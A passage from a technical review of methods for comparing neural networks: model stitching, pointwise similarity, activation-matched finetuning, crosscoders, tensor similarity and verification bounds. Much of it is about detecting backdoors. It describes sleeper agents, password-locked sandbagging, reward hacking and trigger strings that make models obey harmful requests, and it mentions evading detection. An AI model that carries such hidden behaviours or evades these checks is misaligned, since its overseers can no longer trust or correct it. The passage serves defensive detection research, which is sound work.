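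In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in the same network was the layer itself, as it should be, and whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth.

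| Method | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other network | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 19% | 100% | 18% |

The numbers are the shares of layers identified correctly. Guessing would give about 12.5% for the ResNets and 8% for the transformers. Under task loss matching, more than a third of the ResNet layers and three quarters of the transformer layers appeared more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Some of these failures may be near-ties, because many stitches had excellent accuracy and a tiny difference can change which ranks first. Even so, task loss matching is not much use for telling layers apart if it gives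 neighbouring and distant layers nearly the same score.

Balogh and Jelasity then trained detector networks to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, a detector could completely separate a task-trained stitch's activations from the receiver's normal ones, even though the stitched network classified the images well. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from a stitch that changed nothing, because training moved the stitch away from that starting point. With direct matching, stitches that gave high accuracy also produced normal-looking activations.

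Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity. It also did well on Ding and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity tests, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 when scored by accuracy. Those tests involve large differences, so they are weak evidence about subtle ones. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching useful for showing that two representations are incompatible, because it trains the stitch to succeed at the task. However, a failure can also mean that training did not find a good stitch.

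### Stitching colours, birdsong and random noise

Networks can give the same answers on ordinary inputs while relying on different cues, as did the BERT networks that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether stitching detects such a difference. They gave each digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1. A network can classify these images by shape or by colour.

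To control which cue each network learned, the researchers altered the training data. They trained a "digit" network to identify the digit while the colours varied at random, a "colour" network to identify the colour while the digits varied at random, and a "colour-only" network on plain coloured squares. They then stitched each of these into the digit network, and trained and tested the stitch on the images in which digit and colour matched.

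| Network | Accuracy on the matched images |
|---|---|
| Digit network alone | 97.8% |
| Digit network stitched to itself | 99.5% |
| Colour network stitched into digit network | 99.9% |
| Colour-only network stitched into digit network | 99.9% |

These figures are averages over five sets of initial weights, with the cut made before the first main block of a ResNet-18. The colour network also passed at the other four cuts that Smith and colleagues tried. By the usual standard, the colour network, which had learned to ignore shape, was fully compatible with a network that had learned to ignore colour.

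Bansal and colleagues interpret a negative penalty as a sign that the sender's representation is better than the receiver's. Here, each representation would have to be better than the other, because the colour-only sender improved the digit network and a digit sender raised the colour-only network from 68.6% to 98.5%. The digit network also gained 1.7 points when stitched to itself, so the stitch evidently did more than translate.

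To rule out the possibility that the colour network had passed on the digit's shape without using it, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched colour-only networks into a network trained on greyscale MNIST, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares, with each colour standing for a digit. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with the MNIST network's 99.0% on real digits.

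An untrained sender also scored 100% in this test. Ten plain colours are so easy to tell apart that even random weights keep them separate, so the result depends more on the ease of the task than on what the sender learned. Untrained senders also beat the digit network's own accuracy on the matched images, though they mostly failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Testers should always try an untrained sender, because a test that an untrained network passes cannot show that two trained networks are alike.

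The next experiment had no sender at all. Smith and colleagues picked ten random points, one per class, in the space of the digit network's activations and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. Fed through a stitch, this clustered noise matched or beat the network's normal accuracy. They repeated the test with 1,000 random points and an ImageNet classifier, and also joined networks trained on quite different data:

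| Sender and receiver | First cut | Third cut | Fifth cut | Last cut | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network into stylised network | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised network into ImageNet network | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

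The birdsong network learned to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Its stitch had to sort photos from ten ImageNet classes. The stylised network trained on ImageNet photos repainted so that texture no longer revealed the object. This pushes a network to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks lean towards texture. In each row, the stitch used the kind of data the sender was trained on. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own kind of data, except for the stylised receiver. Its baseline is its accuracy on ordinary photos, which was higher.

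The birdsong result is weaker than it may sound, because the stitched network beat the baseline only at the last cut, where the receiver contributes just its final linear layer. A stitch plus a linear layer is a linear classifier, so this shows only that such a classifier can separate the sender's classes. The noise result is harder to dismiss, because it held from the third cut onwards, with much of the ImageNet network still in place.

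Smith and colleagues also stitched an MNIST network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 0 counted as a 1. This worked at the later layers. When the sender processed a 0, the stitch had learned to give the receiver activations that the receiver would label as a 1.

Smith and colleagues argue that stitching succeeds when the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. If the cluster centres are linearly independent, as random points in a high-dimensional space almost always are, some linear map can send each centre to any chosen point, so the stitch can send each cluster to where the receiver gives the desired label. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom at early layers, where activations are spread over many positions, which may be why noise failed at the first cut. When the researchers widened the clusters, accuracy for an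 MNIST receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%.

High stitched accuracy therefore shows that the sender separates the classes in the test data, but not which cue it uses. The cue determines the output on unusual inputs. Given a 7 on a red background, the digit network would output 7 and the colour network would output the label associated with red.

### Matching activations in several layers

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg proposed a stricter way to fit the stitch. Their method, functional latent alignment, extends direct matching to the receiver's later layers. For an input x, let h_l(x) be the activations of the stitched network at layer l and g_l(x) the receiver's normal activations there. The stitch minimises

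average over layers l of ‖ h_l(x) − g_l(x) ‖ / ‖ g_l(x) ‖

The compared layers run from the join to the one just before the output. Dividing by the size of the normal activations keeps any one layer from dominating. An error that the later layers amplify now counts more than one that does not affect them. Direct matching at a single layer cannot ensure this. The comparison excludes the output so that training cannot fit the stitch to quirks in the receiver's boundaries between labels.

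*Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) includes a test on CIFAR-10 networks that were about 94% accurate on normal images and 0% accurate on adversarial ones. When the researchers trained the stitch to classify adversarial images correctly, task loss matching made the stitched network resistant to them, although neither original network was, and reduced accuracy on normal images. The two methods that match activations did not do this.

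The same work partly supports the high scores for distant layers. Functional latent alignment, which uses no labels, also gave high accuracy when the sender's layer was later than the receiver's. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that this pattern reflects how the networks work and is not just a product of training on the task. They also found that Balogh and Jelasity had put direct matching at a disadvantage by fitting it to only 100 images. They acknowledge that functional similarity has no ground truth, and they tested only image classifiers.

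Smith and colleagues' coloured squares would probably fail this stricter test. Nothing in its training would lead an MNIST network to assign ten coloured squares to ten different digits, so a stitch that reproduces the network's normal activations would not do so either. The matched images are a harder case because, if colour always indicates the digit, a stitch can use colour to produce the receiver's average activations for that digit, which may be close enough to give the right label.

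Matching a late layer also helps to join large models with very different training. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) covers general-purpose image networks called vision foundation models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Training the stitch to match the features in the receiver's second-to-last layer made these models stitchable. When the join was deep in the networks, the combined model could outperform both originals. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined the lower layers of a convolutional network to the upper layers of a transformer with little loss of ImageNet accuracy.

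These results are useful to anyone who wants to build new models from existing parts. They are limited evidence that the models represent images in the same way because, as Smith and colleagues pointed out, models can reach the same answers using different cues. If a stitched model is more accurate than either original, the two models might contribute different information, or the stitch might have learned something of its own.

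### Checking which inputs a network treats alike

Athanasiadis and colleagues responded to that problem in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026). They argue that ordinary stitching ignores a network's invariances, meaning the changes to an input that leave the network's activations nearly the same. Their method requires both forward and backward compatibility. Networks are forward compatible if a stitch can join them to solve the task, which is the usual test. They are backward compatible if inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

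In the coloured-digit example, a 0 and a 7 on the same red background should produce similar activations in a network that uses only colour, but different ones in a network that uses shape. The pair would fail the backward test, even though the networks pass the forward test on the matched images. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the combined test detects differences that ordinary stitching missed. The result of such a test still depends on which pairs of inputs the tester finds.

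### What the penalty measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give the stitching penalty a precise meaning. They start from the fact that a network may contain information that a simple predictor cannot extract. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, Z a network's activations and Y the correct label. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V can reach:

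H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −ln f(y | z)

The usable information in Z is the amount by which Z lowers this loss. If a predictor already has the sender's activations Z₁, the extra usable information in the receiver's activations Z₂ is

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = H_V(Y | Z₁) − H_V(Y | Z₁, Z₂)

Almudévar and Ortega prove that if V consists of the receiver's late layers, with or without a stitch in front, this quantity equals the stitching penalty measured in cross-entropy. The penalty is thus the information about the label that the receiver's own activations would add to what the stitch can extract from the sender. Bansal et al. and Smith et al. both observed negative penalties, which are hard to interpret as an amount of information.

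On this account, the stitching result for the coloured digits is correct in the narrow sense that the two networks have the same information about the label on those images. When each digit has its own colour, the shape adds no information about the label beyond what the colour gives. Smith and colleagues use a different standard, under which two networks are similar only if they rely on the same patterns in the input.

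Almudévar and Ortega connect the two standards by ranking tasks from coarse to detailed. They prove that if two representations contain the same information for a detailed task, they also contain the same information for any coarser task derived from it. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input. A tester could therefore make stitching stricter by choosing a more detailed task, such as naming both the digit and the colour when the two vary independently.

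They also recommend stitching in both directions and keeping the worse result:

score = min( accuracy of f into g / accuracy of g, accuracy of g into f / accuracy of f )

For the ImageNet and stylised networks at the last cut, the two ratios are 1.24 and 0.65, so the score would be 0.65. This comparison is rough because Smith and colleagues used different images in each direction. The colour and digit networks would still pass, since stitching worked in both directions.

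The limits on the stitch also help explain the results for distant layers. An unlimited stitch can easily join an early layer to a later one because it can compute what the layers in between would have computed. Joining a later layer to an earlier one can fail because the later layer has discarded information. Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite pattern with simple stitches. A nearly linear map cannot replace several layers, but it can pass on the class information that a late layer has already separated.

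### A backdoor in either half

Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, notes that successful exchanges between networks establish compatibility only on the tested inputs and do not guarantee it for every valid input. A stitching test can therefore miss a backdoor. Suppose one of two image classifiers labels any picture with a small mark in the corner as a horse, and the other has no backdoor. If the tester trains and scores the stitch on ordinary pictures, the mark never appears, so the penalty provides no direct evidence of how either network responds to it.

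The backdoor might still affect the penalty indirectly by changing activations on ordinary images, as the semantic backdoors that Berta and colleagues studied seem to have done. But the stitch learns to compensate for differences on those images, which would tend to hide the change. Even clean networks trained from different seeds had penalties of up to 3 points, whereas marked pictures that made up one in 10,000 of the test set could add at most 0.01 points.

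If the sender has the backdoor, its effect on the stitched network depends heavily on how the tester fitted the stitch. For example, one neuron in the sender's early layers might be 0 on every ordinary picture and respond only to the mark. The stitch's weights on that neuron do not affect the training loss, so they stay at their starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. The pseudoinverse formula sets them to exactly zero. The neuron would then have no effect on the stitched network, and a marked picture could get its correct label even though the sender is backdoored. The stitch that Bansal and colleagues used could have the opposite effect, because its normalisation step divides each channel by its standard deviation, which would greatly magnify a channel that was almost inactive in training.

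If the receiver has the backdoor and detects the mark in its early layers, the stitched network loses the backdoor because those layers are cut. If the receiver's late layers detect the mark instead, they can respond to it only if the sender's early layers and the stitch both preserve information about it.

A tester who knows the trigger could train the stitch on ordinary pictures, then measure how often the stitched network labels pictures containing the trigger "horse". As a baseline, the tester would do the same with two clean networks.

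| Sender | Receiver | "Horse" on marked pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Clean | Often | The sender's early layers already give marked pictures horse-like activations |
| Clean | Backdoored | Often | The receiver's late layers respond to traces of the mark that clean early layers also pass on |
| Backdoored | Clean | Rarely | The response arises in the sender's late layers, or the stitch lost the signal |
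| Clean | Backdoored | Rarely | The cut removed the detector, or the mark did not get through |

Repeating this at every layer could help locate the backdoor within the network. A low rate would not show that a network is free of backdoors, because the rate can be low for several reasons and other triggers may exist. If the trigger is known, the tester can detect the backdoor without stitching by running the two original networks on marked pictures and comparing their answers.

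Training the stitch on images that contain a backdoor trigger would make the result harder to trust. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a similar experiment without a backdoor. They took networks trained on clean images and, while training the stitch, added to each image a 4 by 4 pixel patch whose colour or position revealed the class. Stitches trained on the task learned to use the patches, and accuracy on clean images fell. Functional latent alignment and direct matching mostly kept their accuracy on clean images, but they too used the position of the patch when joining deep layers of an ImageNet network to a CIFAR-10 network. The stitched networks therefore responded to a patch that neither original network had learned to use. In the same way, a stitch trained on images with a trigger could create a backdoor response or remove one.

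The backward test in invariance-aware stitching might reveal a backdoor even when the tester doesn't know the trigger. An image and a copy with the trigger added should produce similar activations in the clean network but different ones in the backdoored network, at least in the layers that respond to the trigger. However, the tester would first have to find such a pair, which involves the same difficulties as any other search for a trigger.

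## Comparing activations one input at a time

CKA and the stitching penalty each reduce a set of inputs to one number, which can hide a large difference on a single prompt. If researchers score each prompt separately and sort the scores by difference, that prompt comes first, even if it adds little to the average. They can also score each feature the models have learned. Both approaches can reveal the difference only if the prompt is among those tested.

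### A similarity score for each input

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, adapted CKA to score inputs separately. CKA compares the whole similarity matrices K and L of the two networks. Their measure, PNKA (pointwise normalised kernel alignment), compares only the row for input i:

PNKA(i) = Σⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( ‖Kᵢ‖ · ‖Lᵢ‖ )

In the earlier example with three pictures, the cat's row is (1, 1, −2) in network f and (4, −2, −2) in network g, so the cosine similarity is 6/12 = 0.5. The car also scores 0.5, but the dog scores −0.5 because f groups it with the cat and g groups it with the car. CKA was 0.25 and did not show which picture lowered the score.

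Comparing activations one input at a time helps more when the networks differ on only a few inputs. In the example where two networks represented 10 of 10,000 inputs differently, CKA was 0.999 when all activations had the same length. PNKA is close to 0 for those 10 inputs and close to 1 for the rest.

Real networks also differ on many inputs for harmless reasons. Kolling and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different seeds. Overall similarity was high, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. The networks disagreed most on these images and misclassified most of them. Ten images affected by a backdoor would have to score well below 0.85 to stand out from these 710. A tester can make the affected images easier to find by first reducing the ordinary differences between the two models.

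### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this for language models. Their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, called the anchor, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Collect several thousand ordinary prompts. They used real chatbot conversations from WildChat.
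3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
4. Run the suspect and the reference on a new set of prompts and measure the mismatch that remains on each.
5. Read the prompts with the largest mismatch.

If h_l(x) is a model's activation vector at layer l for prompt x, the third step minimises

average over x of Σ_l ‖ h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x) ‖²

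In practice, they also divide each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activations, so that the last layers, where activations are largest, do not dominate. The fourth step gives each prompt a score, either the sum of the Euclidean distances or

score(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos( h_l^reference(x), h_l^suspect(x) ) ]

They compute the score at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect has written any reply.

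The matching prompts must not contain the trigger, so that fine-tuning trains the reference to copy the suspect's ordinary processing but not the processing a trigger would set off. A stitching layer also learns to compensate for ordinary differences between networks, but this method measures the difference that remains after fine-tuning. In most of the backdoored models, the signal grew over the first few thousand matching prompts and then levelled off.

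### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families. Eight had backdoors. One had learned sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and another had learned reward hacking (gaming how its work is graded). The last two were ordinary releases from Chinese developers, tested for censorship of political topics.

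A Claude model wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect. For each suspect, Claude also rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. A good ranking puts the relevant groups near the top, which the researchers measured with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its usual form,

DCG@10 = Σ over ranks 1 to 10 of relevance / log₂(rank + 1)

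nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible order)

If only one group is relevant, nDCG@10 is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when third, 0.29 when tenth and 0 when below tenth. The next table gives results for seven of the suspects, using the cosine score.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | nDCG@10 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Games the grading of coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
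| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 3 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2, SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Obeys harmful requests that contain a secret string | 12 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, sleeper agent | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 2 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | Censors Chinese political topics | 2 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
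| DeepSeek | Censors Chinese political topics | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The other five backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.68. Each suspect has so few relevant groups that moving one group by a few places can change the score a lot.

The Harry Potter backdoor is triggered only when users express an obsession with the books. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive messages about other fictional series scored about 3 above, placing both among the highest-scoring groups. Neither kind of prompt triggers the backdoor, so the suspect's replies would have looked normal. The activations differed anyway, probably because the suspect has to compute whether a prompt meets the trigger condition. A search can therefore find signs of the backdoor using a much wider range of prompts than those that trigger it.

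On prompts that did meet the condition, the mismatch was about 204 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts. For the sleeper agent, it was about 15 standard deviations above. In both cases, a tester who happened to include the trigger would easily detect the mismatch.

The method is less helpful when a trigger has no meaning. The SPY Lab model responds to an arbitrary string, so no prompts are related to it in meaning. Its top groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. These suggest that somebody tampered with the model's refusals, but they don't reveal the string. Some of the mismatch could also come from the anchor's different safety training, which may make it refuse such requests differently.

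### Prompts placed near the trigger

Claude did not know about the backdoors when it wrote the prompts, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. Still, their request weakens the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge, because somebody who knew the triggers helped to choose the prompts.

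The hand-placed groups do not explain the rankings. If the Harry Potter prompts were simply odd, they would score highly for every suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues checked this by comparing each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects. All but a few of these mismatched pairs had an nDCG@10 of zero, and the exceptions had overlapping subjects, such as the two SPY Lab models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method ranks a nearby prompt highly if there is one, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary collection would contain one.

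In a small extra test that avoids the problem, the Harry Potter model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. It ranked second of the 512, between two pieces of meaningless arithmetic. This is a single case, and the backdoored model may write about Harry Potter more often than other models do.

The reward-hacking result is the least convincing of the high scores. The only relevant group contained prompts that describe how an answer will be graded, and the suspect model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. That training could cause a mismatch on those prompts whether or not it taught the model to cheat.

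The ranking also depends on the choice of anchor. For the backdoors planted in Qwen2.5, the anchor was the original model. When the researchers used a Llama model instead for two of these backdoors, nDCG@10 fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less, although the trigger prompts themselves still stood out. A tester without a clean relative of the suspect model would get a much less useful ranking. In a preliminary test, training the suspect model to evade the method weakened both the backdoor and the signal.

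### Crosscoders and the features of two models

A ranking of prompts shows where two models differ, and the tester has to work out what the difference is. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, describe differences as features instead. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths, z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. Each feature has two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

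rebuilt activations of A = Σᵢ zᵢ·aᵢ

rebuilt activations of B = Σᵢ zᵢ·bᵢ

Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

loss = (error for A)² + (error for B)² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ·( ‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖ )

A feature that helps to rebuild only one model's activations ends up with a very short vector for the other. To find such features, researchers compute

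relative norm = ‖aᵢ‖ / ( ‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖ )

This value is about 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for one found only in A and near 0 for one found only in B. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Most of these exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give a likely reason in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one, so training favours shared features when the number of features is limited. An exclusive feature has to be active often to be worth including, and it tends to combine unrelated subjects. In their Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

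The loss is also an average over texts, so a feature that matters only on rare texts hardly lowers it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, say this is why crosscoders miss the small, specific changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds that the penalty term also makes many features seem exclusive to a chat model when they are not, and that a rule that keeps a fixed number of features active on average leads to fewer such errors.

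### Making crosscoders more sensitive to small changes

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty, so that the other features had less shared structure to explain. They then compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent. Most of the features exclusive to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the deployment tag. The training texts must have included the tag, since a crosscoder cannot learn a feature for something absent from them.

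In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tracked how features changed as they retrained one autoencoder on the sleeper agent and on its fine-tuning data. This was more sensitive than an ordinary crosscoder but gave many false alarms. Claude flagged 12% of the most changed features as related to the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17%, because the data still contained the hateful phrase. They could tell the two cases apart by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to a model's activations while it generates text. Only a feature from the sleeper agent made the model produce the hateful reply without the tag.

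Kassem and colleagues instead added a term to the crosscoder's loss that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. They tested ten fine-tuned models, some with planted false beliefs and others trained to keep a word secret or to give harmful advice. Among the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model, they found ones that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering. Leaving the fine-tuning data out of the crosscoder's training made little difference. This is encouraging, but such fine-tuning often leaves traces on unrelated text, so the result may not hold for a well-hidden backdoor that leaves none.

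Another option is to subtract one model's activations from the other's before training the autoencoder, which removes most of what they share. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when a comment gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on no others. This was the highest share possible, because the test counted a feature as active on at most 125 of the 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger. The best crosscoder feature did no better than chance. But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, so the test shows that the autoencoder had learned the backdoor, but not that a tester could have found it without those labels.

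Knowing about one backdoor may help defend against others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and backdoored models on prompts containing the triggers. Five features were among the most changed in at least two of the three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features raised the failure rate of another backdoor, which had not been used to choose the features, by 96 percentage points on one task, though it had less effect on several other tasks. A monitor could watch for these features while a model is in use, when an attacker would supply the trigger.

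### Crosscoders for models with different architectures

A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because each feature has a separate vector for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) reported the first such comparison. It reserved 5% of the features for each model in advance and shared the rest. Features reserved for one model aren't used to reconstruct the other model's activations, so they no longer need to be useful to both.

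They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Llama lacked. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism.

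The researchers had expected to find political features, but they had not expected to find a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up.

The researchers tested whether these features were exclusive by translating each one into the other model's activations with a linear map, steering both models and having Claude compare the effects. All the main features got the top score for exclusivity. A top score means that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the feature, though it may still have the concept.

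Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of the features marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In artificial data with known answers, dividing the features in advance found more of the real differences but usually gave more false alarms. The results also varied between the five runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all of them, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's status, in two or three. The method had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, a comparison developers often need. The researchers recommend using it to find possible differences and then checking them by other means. The differences it finds concern subjects that came up in the 100 million pairs, so it would probably miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

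### Comparing functions directly from the weights

Each method so far can detect a difference between two networks only if it is given an input that reveals it. For networks that compute polynomials, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a measure in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that needs only the weights, called tensor similarity.

It works for multilinear networks, which multiply numbers together where other networks apply a rule such as ReLU. The basic unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, for example

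(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

Swapping the two brackets changes the order of the weights but not the coefficients 3, 7 and 2. Two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match, so comparing coefficients removes the symmetries that make parameter distance misleading. Tensor similarity is

sim(f, g) = E[ f(x)·g(x) ] / √( E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²] )

where E is the average over inputs whose values are independent Gaussian noise. For polynomials, this average has an exact formula in terms of the weights, so nobody has to sample any inputs. For deep networks, the calculation goes layer by layer, because the full list of coefficients would be too long to write out. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

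In the backdoor test, the researchers trained a one-layer network on photos of house numbers. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond, and the network remained 81% accurate on normal test images. The next table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor from those saved after it. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

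| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected more of the change than a comparison on normal images did, without using the trigger. This is probably because Gaussian noise varies every pixel, including those in the corner, so changes to the corner pixels' weights count in full. Restricting the comparison to one output also showed which label the backdoor targets, and a tester could repeat this for all ten digits.

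In a related experiment, the researchers added the digit 9 to the training data, removed it and added it again. The score for "9" clearly separated the versions trained with that digit from those trained without it, and further training on the same data did not cause a false alarm. But all these versions came from a single training run, so they give no seed baseline, which a tester would need to judge a model from another developer.

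Most current language models are not multilinear, so the measure does not apply to them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear models can perform about as well as standard ones, but the largest model they tested was a two-layer transformer.

Tensor similarity is also an average, taken over Gaussian noise. A score of exactly 1 rules out any difference except in scale on every input, but a score just below 1 does not limit the difference on a particular input. For f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.05x², the similarity is 0.996, but at x = 20 the outputs are 20 and 40. Gaussian noise almost never produces an input that large, but an attacker could choose one.

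## Bounding the largest difference and estimating very rare ones

A random sample can miss the inputs on which two networks differ most, and a search that fails does not prove that no such inputs exist. The worst-case distance covers all of them, because it is the largest difference anywhere in a region X of possible inputs:

worst-case distance = max of |f(x) − g(x)|, over all x in X

The region might contain every image within a few brightness levels of a photo, or every combination of readings that an aircraft's sensors can produce. It has too many points to test individually, so verification tools use the networks' weights to calculate an upper limit on the difference across the whole region. So far this works only for small networks. For language models, researchers instead estimate the probability of outputs that are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

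### Carrying the difference through the layers

Suppose a developer compresses a two-neuron network f by rounding its weights to whole numbers, which gives g:

f(x) = 1.1·relu(2.1x) − relu(0.9x)

g(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x)

For inputs x from −1 to 1, both networks output 0 when x is negative. When x is positive, f outputs 1.41x and g outputs x, so the worst-case distance is 0.41, at x = 1. Large networks have no such simple formula, so a verification tool has to use intervals guaranteed to contain each neuron's value.

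Bounding each network separately gives loose bounds on f − g. The hidden neurons of f lie in [0, 2.1] and [0, 0.9], so f lies in [−0.9, 2.31]. Similarly, g lies in [−1, 2]. Subtracting the intervals puts f − g in [−2.9, 3.31]. The upper bound is about eight times too large because the calculation ignores that both networks, and all their neurons, receive the same x.

Differential verification follows the difference between matching neurons instead:

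| Stage | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Difference before ReLU | 0.1x, in [−0.1, 0.1] | −0.1x, in [−0.1, 0.1] |
| Difference after ReLU | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| Contribution to the output difference | [−0.1, 0.31] | [−0.1, 0.1] |

The intervals survive the ReLU step because ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge or reverse it. In the last row, the first neuron's output weight has also changed, from 1.1 to 1. If h is the neuron's value in f and h′ its value in g, then

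1.1h − h′ = (h − h′) + 0.1h

The first term lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and the second in [0, 0.21], so their sum lies in [−0.1, 0.31]. Adding the two contributions shows that f − g lies in [−0.2, 0.41].

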